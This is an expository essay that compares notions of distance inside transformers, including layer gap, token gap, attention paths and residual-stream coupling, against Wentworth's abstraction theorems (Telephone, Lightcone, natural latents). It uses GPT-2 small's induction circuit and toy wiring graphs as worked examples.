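# Notions of distance inside transformers: layer depth, token position, attention paths and the residual stream

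## Why abstraction needs a distance, and the parts of a transformer

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture from AI alignment research about why different minds arrive at the same concepts. John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, divides it into two claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters "far away" from the system is much smaller than a full description of it, and these small summaries are the objects and concepts that people already use. The second is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will come to use roughly the same summaries. If both hold, a neural network trained on data about the world should contain concepts that people can recognise.

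A gas is the standard example. Listing the position and velocity of every molecule in a room would take an enormous amount of data, and almost none of it would help predict anything on the other side of the room, whereas the temperature would. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers chunks of gas at thermal equilibrium, a macroscopic distance apart. Each chunk has the same temperature, so one can measure it in any of them, and once it is known, the details of one chunk don't help predict the details of another. The chunks must be far apart because molecules that have just collided share details that temperature doesn't capture. The separation can also be in time. In the version in *natural latents the concepts*, the average energy of a gas carries over from one moment to a much later one, while chaos wipes out all other information.

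Physical space defines what "far away" means for a gas, or for a gear whose countless atoms affect the rest of the gearbox only through one angle. Nothing similar defines distance in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Its internal state consists of lists of numbers, and being next to each other in a list doesn't make two numbers related. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the whole space containing these lists, along with every matrix that acts on it, would not change the model's behaviour.

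The mathematics of abstraction does not supply the missing distance either. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems require two observers to agree on how to divide a system into parts. The parts need not be separated in space or time, though Wentworth and Lorell usually picture them that way. A feature of a language model is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in one of these spaces. Anyone who wants to call a feature a natural abstraction must therefore first choose a notion of distance. At least four choices have some merit, and all four are based on the model's structure.

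### The parts of a transformer

The running example is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers have studied its internals in unusual detail. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, keeps a vector of 768 numbers at every position in the text, and accepts at most 1,024 positions at a time.

Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. For each token, the model looks up a vector, the token embedding, and adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a vector kept at each position that every later component reads from and adds to. Each layer has two stages, attention followed by an MLP.

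An attention head moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that two separate operations are at work in it: one fixes which positions the head reads, the other what it copies from them. For the first, the head computes a *query* from the vector at the current position and a *key* from the vector at each position up to and including the current one. Where query and key match well, the position gets a large weight, and the weights add up to one. For the second, the head multiplies the vector at each position by a pair of matrices, W_V and W_O, which squeeze it through 64 dimensions and back out to 768. The head's output at position i is the weighted sum

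Δ(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j,

where x_j is the residual stream at position j, A_ij is the weight that position i puts on position j, and j runs only over positions up to i. GPT-2 small never draws on later text.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron measures how far the stream points along one direction, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of a second direction back into the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes heads as mostly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in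 the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

Everything in this account that changes the stream does so by addition. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the vector that a given layer receives at position i as

x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + Σ_c Δ_c(i),

where emb(t_i) is the embedding of the token at that position, pos(i) is the position vector, and the sum runs over all components c in earlier layers. At the entrance to GPT-2 small's last layer this comes to 145 terms: two embeddings, the outputs of 132 heads and those of 11 MLP layers. No term shrinks with age. What a head in the first layer added is still there eleven layers later, unless some component in between has added its negative. This is why one might suspect that a transformer has no "far away" at all, and that the stream puts every component next to every other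 (Elhage and colleagues describe the implied direct connections as "virtual weights").

The equation needs two qualifications. First, each component reads a normalised copy of the stream. Most of the normalisation is a fixed linear operation, which Wang folds into the component's weights, but each position still has a scaling factor that varies with the input. Second, many newer models have no pos(i) term and instead rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, though Wang notes that the stream in these models still carries positional information. Barez and colleagues add that Llama 3 uses another form of attention and gated MLPs, and that DeepSeek-V3 has MLPs made up of many specialised "experts". These changes alter what happens inside a block, but the block still adds its result to the stream.

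### Information, order and distance

Suppose a line of scribes copies a chronicle, each from the copy before, and each makes a few mistakes. The *mutual information* between two copies, X and Y, is the number of bits you learn about one by reading the other. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. Mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent, and it is the same whichever copy you read first.

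The copies form a *Markov chain*. The third depends on the first only through the second, so someone who has the second learns nothing more about the third by looking at the first. Mutual information with the original therefore never rises from one copy to the next. A *Markov blanket* extends this idea to variables that need not form a line. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side independent of those on the other. Copies four and six together form a blanket around copy five. The information that survives fifty copyings, perhaps the names of the kings and the order of the battles, is the chronicle's analogue of temperature, and the number of copyings corresponds to distance in metres.

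That number behaves like a distance in the strict sense, which mathematicians call a *metric*. A metric is zero from a thing to itself, positive between different things, and the same in both directions. Going from one place to another by way of a third is also never shorter than going direct (the triangle inequality). A *causal order*, by contrast, specifies which things can affect which, and it runs one way. Copy two influenced copy five and not the reverse, although the distance between them is three copyings in either direction.

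Inside a transformer the two can come apart completely. Take two heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small. The layer gap between them is zero, which ought to make them the closest of neighbours, yet neither can affect the other while the model processes a text, because both read the stream before either has written to it. A head in the first layer can affect a head in the last, at the largest layer gap the model allows. (Since different heads can have a gap of zero, the layer gap is a metric on layers but not, strictly, on components.)

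### One circuit, four distances

A small mechanism called the *induction circuit*, which continues patterns that have occurred before, involves all four candidates. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces it on the sequence "a b c a b", which the circuit continues with "c".

This takes two heads. At every position, a *previous-token head* attends to the token just before and adds a record of it to the residual stream, so the position that holds "c" now also records that "b" came before it. In a later layer, an *induction head* at the final "b" forms a query for positions preceded by "b". The key at "c" matches, so the head attends there and copies "c" forward as the likely next token. This mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, and Elhage and colleagues observed such heads working on repeated sequences of random tokens.

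One layer of attention would not be enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the position to copy from and the position that needs the answer initially share no information, so an earlier step has to give them some in common. Training produced this order in a small model that *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) tracked. No head had specialised by step 120, but by step 200, as the error dropped, heads in the first layer had become previous-token heads and heads in the second had become induction heads.

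GPT-2 small has both previous-token heads and induction heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found them while tracing how the model predicts "Mary" at the end of a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The induction heads help to register that "John" has occurred twice. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one linked pair, previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5 (layer number first, then head number, both counted from zero). In Wang's map of the whole model, computed from the weights alone, 4.11 ranks as the strongest influence among earlier heads on the keys of all five main induction heads. Two of these are in layer 5, one in layer 6 and two in layer 7.

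Suppose a long document has "b c" at positions 10 and 11, and "b" appears again at position 900. Head 4.11 writes its mark at position 11. Head 7.10, one of the layer-7 heads, reads that mark and writes "c" at position 900. How far apart are the two heads?

| Candidate | What one measures | From 4.11 to 7.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer gap | layers between the two components | 3, out of a possible 11 |
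| Token gap | positions between the places where they write | 889, out of a possible 1,023 |
| Attention path | attention steps that carry information from one place to the other | 1 |
| Subspaces of the residual stream | match between the directions one writes and the directions the other reads | the closest match among all earlier heads, for the keys of 7.10 |

The two heads are adjacent by attention path, even though the token gap between them is nearly as large as the model allows. The token gap also depends more on the text than on the heads. If "b" had returned after ten tokens, the same circuit would have done the same job across a gap of about ten. The architecture fixes the layer gap. An attention path depends on both the weights and the text, because it exists only where a head attends to the earlier position. It also has a direction, so information cannot travel from position 900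 back to position 11.

The number of attention steps also depends on whether we count influences on attention weights as well as the content that moves, a choice the table doesn't show. Here, the identity of "c" moves from position 11 to position 900. The mark that 4.11 left raises the weight that 7.10 puts on position 11, but the mark itself need not move. Elhage and colleagues call this influence on the keys *K-composition*, and distinguish it from *V-composition*, in which a later head carries onward what an earlier one wrote. Counting only the content that moves would leave 4.11 off the path, while counting every influence on the outcome would include it and give two steps from the first "b" to position 900.

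The last row is based on the *coupling coefficient*, a number from 0 to 1 that Wang computes for any pair of components. If W is the matrix through which one component writes and R the matrix through which a later one reads, then C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two single neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. 1 − C is not a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose one neuron writes along a direction u, a second reads along u and writes along v, at right angles to u, and a third reads along v. Then the first is at distance zero from the second and the second is at distance zero from the third, but the first and third are at distance one, the maximum.

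Closeness in this sense also doesn't show how much a connection matters. When Wang froze the output of head 4.11 at its average value, GPT-2 small lost only 1.9% of the benefit it normally gets from seeing a block of random tokens a second time. Freezing the five induction heads removed 60.8% of that benefit. Other components evidently do much of what 4.11 does, so the two-head explanation is a simplification even for a model this small. A strong coupling means that the weights allow information to pass through a connection, but measuring how much passes on a given text requires an experiment on the running model.

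## What the theorems about abstraction require

Wentworth has tried several times to turn "the information that matters far away" into a theorem, and each version assumes some structure. The Telephone Theorem requires a series of barriers, and distance is the number of barriers between two things. The Lightcone Theorem requires a graph, and distance is the number of edges. The theorems about natural latents, which Wentworth proved with David Lorell, require only that the system be divided into parts.

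### The Telephone Theorem

The Telephone Theorem is named after the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line of players and comes out garbled. Wentworth's idea is that physical systems work in much the same way. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), he pictures a spinning gear as nested layers of metal. The centre can affect the rim only through every layer in between, so each layer is a Markov blanket. The layers, labelled M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on from the inside out, form a Markov chain, and two things are far apart if many layers lie between them.

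How much does M_n still reveal about M_1 when n is large? Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, turned Wentworth's sketch of an answer into a full proof. It goes roughly like this:

1. Because the blankets form a Markov chain, I(M_1; M_{n+1}) can't be larger than I(M_1; M_n).
2. Mutual information can't fall below zero, and a sequence that never rises and has a floor must level off. Beyond some point, the loss from one blanket to the next is therefore smaller than any tolerance you care to name.
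3. That loss equals I(M_1; M_n | M_{n+1}), the number of bits that M_n would add about M_1 for someone who already knew M_{n+1}. (M_n and M_{n+1} together supply I(M_1; M_{n+1}) + I(M_1; M_n | M_{n+1}) bits about M_1. But M_{n+1} adds nothing to M_n, so the total is just I(M_1; M_n).)
4. Far enough along the chain, then, M_n and M_{n+1} support almost the same guesses about M_1. In symbols, P(M_1 | M_n) ≈ P(M_1 | M_{n+1}).

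The function f_n(M_n) = P(M_1 | M_n) gives the probabilities that someone who has seen only M_n should assign to each possible value of M_1. It contains all the information M_n has about M_1, and by step 4, f_n(M_n) ≈ f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}). Wentworth calls this kind of equality a *deterministic constraint*. It means that you can compute the same quantity, such as the gear's speed of rotation, from either of two neighbouring blankets. Quantities like these carry whatever information survives over a long distance.

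Information disappears over many steps if each step damages it even slightly. Suppose a line of people pass on the result of a coin toss, and each person misreports what they heard 10% of the time. The first copy carries 0.53 bits about the toss, the fifth 0.08, the tenth less than 0.01, and the twentieth about 0.0001. If nobody made mistakes, every copy would carry the full bit.

The constraint only has to become exact in the limit, so many noisy copies can replace one perfect copy. In another of Wentworth's examples, you cut two pieces of string to match the length of an original, throw the original away, cut two more to match each of the new ones, and so on. Every cut has a random error with standard deviation σ, but the number of strings doubles each time, so their errors increasingly cancel. The average length of any generation still estimates the original length to within about σ.

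Distance in this theorem is the number of blankets, and whoever applies the theorem has to choose them. One could cut a gear into nested rings or parallel slices, or take the whole gear at successive moments. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that the resulting abstraction depends on this choice. A blanket has to intercept every route from one side to the other, so not every choice is allowed. If the first player in the game could also repeat the message directly to the tenth, the ninth player would no longer be a blanket between them.

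### What the Telephone Theorem leaves open

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires the surviving information to be small, and the theorem doesn't show this. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem still applies, but nothing is lost and f_n can be as complicated as the message itself. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth wrote that the claim about small summaries was "now basically proven", while noting that he had yet to address their dimension. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the claim was about low dimension. Wentworth conceded the point, replying that intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice and that this was arguably not true in general.

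Other readers found the result close to a tautology. By definition, P(M_1 | M_n) contains all the information M_n carries about M_1, and a quantity that never increases and has a lower bound must converge. That seems a fair description of the proof, but the theorem is useful in practice because it narrows the search to quantities that have the same value in successive blankets. The alternative, computing the joint distribution of distant parts, is infeasible for a large system.

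The theorem and the hypothesis also summarize different things. The theorem fixes M_1 and describes the information about it in increasingly distant blankets, so f_n is a summary of the distant blanket. The hypothesis is about a summary of the nearby thing that is good for predicting whatever is far away from it. The proof doesn't show that a single summary of M_1 would work for every distant target.

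Then there is the infinite limit. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it would be lost in the noise. Chan, Lang and Jenner use this example to argue that most interesting abstractions belong to intermediate distances, where the theorem guarantees very little. (A transformer with 12 layers doesn't have an infinite limit to take.)

### Redundant information

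Wentworth next tried to do without a particular choice of blankets. He observed that a good abstraction can be learned in many places. For example, any small patch of a gear is enough to tell how fast the whole gear is turning. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* makes this precise with *resampling*, which starts from a set of variables with a known joint distribution. It discards the value of one variable and draws a new value from that variable's distribution given all the others, then repeats this for one variable after another. Any information about the initial state that remains in the final state must have been stored in more than one place, because resampling would otherwise have destroyed it.

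The simplest case is a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always accurate, either can be discarded and restored from the other. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, however, a hundred steps of discarding and restoring will erase practically all information about the original toss. A larger case is a stick with n measurements of its length, each with an error of about σ. Every round of resampling moves the average measurement by about σ/√n in a random direction, so after T rounds it has drifted by roughly σ√(T/n). Information about the length survives if there are far more measurements than rounds, and is lost if there are far fewer.

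Resampling preserves the information described by the Telephone Theorem, which is information that travels far along any sequence of non-overlapping blankets. If a quantity can be computed from each of two separate blankets, resampling a variable in one leaves the other intact, so the variable's new value must agree with the old quantity. Wentworth concluded that the preserved quantities form a single summary that works for every notion of "far away".

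If this result were secure, it would largely settle which distance to choose, but it is less well supported than the Telephone Theorem. In a finite system where no combination of values is impossible, resampling eventually erases everything. Wentworth therefore assumed infinitely many variables, and the outcome can depend on whether the number of variables or the number of steps grows faster. The argument also relies on an earlier theorem in the same essay, that interactions remain local once you know the preserved quantities. Wentworth told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof sketch for that theorem was incorrect and that the theorem itself might be wrong.

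Even a sound proof would not settle which variables to use. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles that are always either both to the left or both to the right of some point. If we describe the system by the particles' two positions, it contains redundant information, because we can work out the side from either position. But a physicist might equally well use the centre of mass and the separation between the particles. Then we can work out the side only from the centre of mass, so that information is no longer redundant, although the system is the same.

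Wentworth replied that physical locality gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and that sensible variables don't mix the states of distant patches. Chan, Lang and Jenner's side remained doubtful, since the centre of mass mixes such states and is a reasonable variable to use. Wentworth's reply is even weaker for the residual stream, which has no physical locality.

### The Lightcone Theorem

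A year later, Wentworth (2023) gave an exact result for finite systems in *The Lightcone Theorem*, which starts with a graph whose nodes are variables. In the directed version, arrows run from each parent variable to its children, the variables that depend directly on it. Two variables are adjacent if one is a parent of the other or if they share a child. Sharing a child matters because knowing the child's value can make its parents dependent. For example, two dice rolls are independent, but if you know that their total is seven, seeing one die tells you the other.

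The distance between two variables is the smallest number of edges on a path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. If the graph is connected, this distance is a metric.

The theorem also uses resampling, but in batches. At each step, you pick some variables, no two adjacent, and redraw each one given the current values of its neighbours. Let X^0 be the state at the start and X^T the state after T steps. Wentworth draws X^0 from the system's own distribution, so X^T has that distribution too and can represent the system. Given X^0, any groups of variables in X^T that are at least 2T apart are exactly independent, for every whole number T.

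The proof depends on a limit to how fast influence spreads, which is where the name comes from. A newly drawn value depends only on its neighbours, so influence travels at most one edge per step. By step T, only random draws made fewer than T edges away can have affected a given variable. If two variables are 2T edges apart, no single draw can have affected both. Given X^0, these draws are the only remaining source of uncertainty, so variables that depend on separate draws are independent.

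Wentworth's original proof takes a longer route. He imagines freezing all the variables at distance T from some region, so that they form a shell around it. Given X^0, which fixes the values in the shell, the inside and the outside are independent. The effects of freezing the shell also spread by one edge per step. In T steps they reach neither the region itself nor anything 2T away from it, so those two must be just as independent without the freezing. (A commenter suggested a shorter argument from the speed limit alone, and Wentworth agreed that it would probably work.)

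In a row of 100 variables, each adjacent to the next, variables 30 and 50 are independent after ten steps of resampling, given the state before those steps. Variables 30 and 45 may still share information that the earlier state doesn't explain.

Choosing T involves a trade-off. When T is zero, X^0 is the system itself, and the theorem is trivial. As T grows, resampling removes more detail, so X^0 provides less information about X^T, but the guarantee covers only variables that are further apart. If no two variables in the graph are at least 2T apart, the guarantee covers nothing. That would be a serious problem for a network in which every component is adjacent to every other.

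X^0 is also a poor summary because it has as many variables as the system. Wentworth proposed keeping only what it implies about X^T, which is the probability of each possible final state. This discards everything irrelevant to X^T, but for a large system the list of probabilities is too long to work with. He left open how to find an approximate summary that is small and easy to use.

One commenter objected that the theorem applies to any groups of variables that are far enough apart, whether or not they correspond to objects, so two people could draw different boundaries and might arrive at different abstractions. Wentworth replied that he expected different choices to give approximately the same summary, at least when T is large. He regarded this summary as all the abstractions at a certain scale, and said that dividing it into individual concepts was a separate problem. His expectation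 is plausible for a gas or a gear, but the Lightcone Theorem doesn't prove it.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell approach abstraction through translation between minds. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a system but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Alice and Bob must first agree on how to divide the system into parts. With two parts, X_1 and X_2, whether Alice can be certain depends on two conditions.

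*Mediation* means that the parts X_1 and X_2 are independent once you know the latent Λ. The error, ε_med, is the number of bits of information that one part still gives about the other when you know Λ, I(X_1; X_2 | Λ). For more than two parts, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution and one in which the parts are independent given Λ. For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls because earlier rolls don't help you predict later ones if you know the bias.

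*Redundancy* means that you can work out a latent Λ′ from either part alone. The error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty that can remain after you see one part, so H(Λ′ | X_1) and H(Λ′ | X_2) are both at most ε_red. For example, you can tell the colour of a bicycle in a photograph from any small patch of its frame. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant summary. The intuition is that X_1 and X_2 both contain the summary, and everything they have in common must go through the mediator. Wentworth and Lorell prove it with diagrams, but *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a commentary on their work, shows that a few lines of information theory are enough. One way to do it is to split the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once you know Λ:

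H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X_1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X_1).

The last term is at most ε_red, because X_1 nearly determines Λ′. For the other term, adding X_2 can only increase what we learn about X_1:

I(Λ′; X_1 | Λ) ≤ I(X_2; X_1 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X_1 | Λ, X_2) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

The first term is the mediation error. The second is at most ε_red, because X_2 also nearly determines Λ′, so X_1 adds little information about it. Altogether, H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red. If both errors are zero, Λ′ is a function of Λ.

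Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and finds the median result, which is in effect the majority outcome, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The first batch's majority outcome is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority unless the coin is very close to fair. Averaged over all possible biases, the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

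If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator determines it. Any latent that Bob uses to explain the connection between X_1 and X_2 is a mediator, so his latent determines hers. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use X_1 itself as his latent, because once he knows X_1 there is nothing left for X_1 and X_2 to share, and he could use X_2 for the same reason. Both choices determine Alice's latent only if each part alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that two natural latents over the same parts contain the same information.

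A natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if the parts are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them, the same kind of quantity that carries information in the Telephone Theorem. For example, two fair coins that agree 90% of the time have no exact natural latent. A constant is perfectly redundant, but it leaves all 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. The first coin's result is a perfect mediator, but seeing only the second coin leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

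The definitions and the proof do not involve distance. In practice, mediation often holds because the parts are far apart, as with the chunks of gas, but one could also try to establish it directly by measuring how much information the parts still give about each other once the latent is known. The theorem does require Alice and Bob to divide the system into the same parts. In the two-particle example, if Alice uses the two positions and Bob uses the centre of mass and the separation, the theorem gives her no guarantee.

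Even when the system is agreed, how finely it is divided into parts affects how useful the result is. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die. Treating each roll as a part gives a poor bound on the error, because the bound grows with the number of parts. Treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as another should give a much better bound.

A weaker kind of latent, which Wentworth and Lorell call *stochastic*, may also contain random noise unrelated to the system. They wanted to prove that whenever an approximate stochastic latent exists, so does an approximate natural latent of the kind defined above. They later reported a fatal flaw in their first proof, and a new proof followed about a year after the original. The theorems given here don't depend on it.

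All of these results have a more basic limitation, because information theory doesn't account for how difficult a computation is. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. So even if Bob's latent determines Alice's, the translation may be too difficult to compute. Similarly, a residual stream may contain information in a form that no later component can use.

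The table sets out what each theorem needs and what it provides in return.

| Theorem | Structure it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone Theorem | A chain of nested Markov blankets, with distance equal to the number of blankets | Information about the start levels off, and in the limit successive blankets agree on whatever survives |
| Lightcone Theorem | A graph of variables, with distance equal to the number of edges | Groups of variables at least 2T apart are independent, given the state T resampling steps earlier |
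| Mediator determines redundant summary | An agreed division into parts, with no distance | Any mediator determines any redundant summary, to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits |

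## What the wiring diagram implies

Whether parts of a transformer can be far apart in its wiring diagram depends on which variables one draws as nodes. If the nodes are the vectors that components add to the residual stream, almost every pair is adjacent. If they are successive states of the stream, layers can be far apart but tokens cannot. Both results follow from the definitions and don't depend on the trained weights. A toy model with 3 layers and 4 tokens, where each layer has one attention head followed by one MLP, is large enough to show them.

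### The component graph

The *component graph* has a node for each component's output and an arrow from one node to another wherever the second component reads what the first wrote. Researchers routinely use this graph to study circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) search it for circuits in models with 234 to 1,188 components.

The smallest of these models, Gemma 2 2B, has 26 layers, each with 8 heads and one MLP, which makes 27,261 pairs of components. In 26,533 of these pairs, one component can read the other's output directly. The remaining 728 are pairs of heads in the same layer, which can't affect each other but share a child, the MLP that follows them. Every pair is therefore adjacent by the Lightcone Theorem's definition.

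This drawing ignores token position. We can include it by giving every position its own copy of each node. The toy model then has seven nodes per position (the embedding, three head outputs and three MLP outputs), or 28 in total.

Since a head reads every position up to its own, the last-layer head at position 4 reads 20 nodes: all the embeddings and all component outputs from before layer 3. These nodes share a child, so they are all adjacent to one another. For example, the first token's embedding is adjacent to the second-layer MLP's output at the fourth token. Including the last layer, 264 of the 378 pairs of nodes are adjacent, and no two nodes are more than three edges apart. In GPT-2 small with a full context, about 91% of pairs are adjacent, and every exception involves a component in the last layer.

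For T = 2, the Lightcone Theorem covers only groups at least four edges apart, and no two groups are more than three edges apart. For T = 1, it covers only pairs that involve the last layer. Adding layers doesn't help, because the greatest distance is still three in a model with 100 layers.

### The state graph

The *state graph* shows the same network with one node for the state of the residual stream at each layer and position. Node (2, 3) is the stream at position 3 after two layers, and (0, 3) is the embedding at that position. The toy model has 16 such states. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines a transformer in much this form. With a causal mask, each layer computes the new state at position i from the previous layer's states at positions 1 to i.

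Every arrow now crosses exactly one layer. States in the same layer are adjacent because the final position in the next layer reads both. The last layer is an exception. Nothing reads its states, so they are two edges apart, through a shared parent. Between different layers, the distance is the layer gap, plus one step if the state in the higher layer is at an earlier position. The path needs that extra step to change position within a layer, because no arrow runs backwards in the text.

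| From | To | Layer gap | Token gap | Distance in the state graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 4) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | (3, 4) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | (3, 4) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 4) | (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The distance depends on the layer gap but not the token gap. In a context of 1,024 tokens, the first position is as close to the last as it is to the second. The Lightcone Theorem can still apply to states separated by enough layers. With T = 3, for instance, it covers states in GPT-2 small that are at least six layers apart.

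Neighbouring words in a text depend on each other before any model reads them, but this adds no edges because all the embeddings are already adjacent. Generating text does add edges, because the last layer's state at one position sets the probabilities for the next token and so becomes a parent of that token's embedding. This makes the top of the network adjacent to the bottom and roughly halves the greatest distance in a deep model.

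The two graphs differ because only one includes the intermediate states of the residual stream. The stream is like the balance of a shared account that several people pay into during the week, and that a shop checks on Friday before handing over goods. If you list only the payments and the sale, every payment affects the sale directly. If you also list each day's balance, Monday's payment affects the sale only through the balances of the days in between. Similarly, many vectors have been added to the residual stream by the last layer, but a component there reads only their sum.

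Both graphs are correct, but the state graph is more informative because it implies independences that the component graph does not. Every component is therefore adjacent to every other only if we leave the residual stream's running sums out of the list of variables. Still, information need not degrade with distance in the state graph, because what one layer adds to the stream can remain there many layers later.

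### Barriers between layers and between tokens

After any given layer, the stream vectors at all positions together form a Markov blanket of the kind that the Telephone Theorem requires, because everything the model does later depends on the text only through them. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, call this the residual Markov property. They tested it by transplanting the stream from a run on one task into a run on another, at each layer in turn. The patched and original output distributions were identical in all six models they tried. The architecture made this result almost certain, but the test does confirm that no other hidden state carries information to later layers.

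The stream at a single position is not a Markov blanket, because information can reach its later layers through other positions. In the toy model, information about the first word can stay at position 1 for two layers and move to position 4 only in the third, without passing through (1, 4) or (2, 4). The induction circuit moves "c" in this way. The stream at a position can therefore hold more information about the input after a later layer than after an earlier one.

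Later positions read from earlier ones in every layer, so a barrier between two tokens has to block all these routes at once. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, language models store them in a *key-value cache*, with one entry for every past token in every layer. This cache is such a barrier, a blanket between what the model has read and what it computes next. Qasim and colleagues report that it takes 136 KB per token on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They show that one could instead store a single 5 KB residual vector per token and recompute the keys and values.

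In either form, the blanket grows with every token and contains the previous blanket, as if each player in the telephone game passed on a transcript of everything so far plus a new line. The theorem still applies, but the entire text survives.

A recurrent network, by contrast, reads one token at a time and must fit everything it retains into a fixed-size state. That state is a Markov blanket between past and future. Because it can't hold an ever-longer text, each update may discard information. The number of tokens between two positions therefore counts the steps at which information can be lost, which is the kind of distance the Telephone Theorem assumes.

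### Counting paths

One can also count all the paths between two nodes, not just find the shortest. For models with attention but no MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues multiply out the layers into a sum with one term for each path from input to output. The shortest path runs from the token embedding straight to the unembedding and skips every layer, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

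The idea is older than transformers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) applied it to image classifiers with residual connections in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Each path either passes through or skips each block, so a network with n blocks has 2^n paths. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives the number that pass through exactly k blocks as n!/(k!(n−k)!). The toy model has six blocks, counting attention and MLP separately, so it has 64 paths. Twenty pass through exactly three blocks, and one passes through all six.

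By this count, a typical path is half as long as the network is deep. The paths that matter for training can be even shorter. Veit and colleagues found that in a 110-layer image model, most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. This finding is about how image models learn, so we can't tell from it which paths a trained language model uses.

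The number of paths also depends on the token gap. In the toy model's state graph, ten paths follow the arrows from the first token's embedding to the last layer at position 4, compared with six from the second, three from the third and one from the fourth. Early tokens have more paths because they have more places at which they can move forward. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that a token's influence on the final state depends on the sum of such paths, each weighted by the attention along it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the same asymmetry as a longer "runway" for early tokens.

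If more paths mean greater closeness, the wiring favours the earliest tokens. Trained attention weights can reverse this. *Transformers need glasses!* argues that models use the most recent tokens easily because they have learned to favour them. The architecture alone does not determine which effect is stronger.

### Additive does not mean linear

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt argues that the architecture does not guarantee that a later layer will respond to an early write in a simple, predictable way, although path expansion suggests that it will. If you add a vector v to the stream partway through the network, the later stream is not the old one plus v, because every later component reads a changed stream and may write something different.

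Suppose the stream has the value 1 along some direction, and an MLP layer subtracts any positive value it finds there, leaving 0. If you add 2 beforehand, the layer subtracts 3 and still leaves 0. The 2 remains a term in the sum, but it has no effect on anything later computed from the sum. Yang and colleagues give a general construction of this type, in which an MLP layer exactly cancels its input and replaces it with another function of that input. With enough such layers, a transformer could imitate a network without residual connections.

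Hewitt also makes the argument in reverse, starting from an ordinary network without residual connections. You can write each layer's state in such a network as a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with weight one on the latest and zero on the rest. Since any network can be written as a sum of earlier outputs, writing it that way doesn't show that it is linear in a useful sense.

Both graphs remain valid despite the objection, because Markov blankets don't require linearity. But the objection limits path expansion, which gives an exact sum for attention-only models once the attention weights and normalisation are fixed. With MLP layers, the response to two writes together is generally not the sum of the responses to each. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes a method called Jet Expansions, which extends the decomposition with a generalisation of Taylor series. The objection also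 shows that adjacency in the component graph doesn't guarantee influence, since one component can read what another wrote, but the write may make no difference in the end. Hewitt grants that residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow. Experiments are needed to determine whether training does find them.

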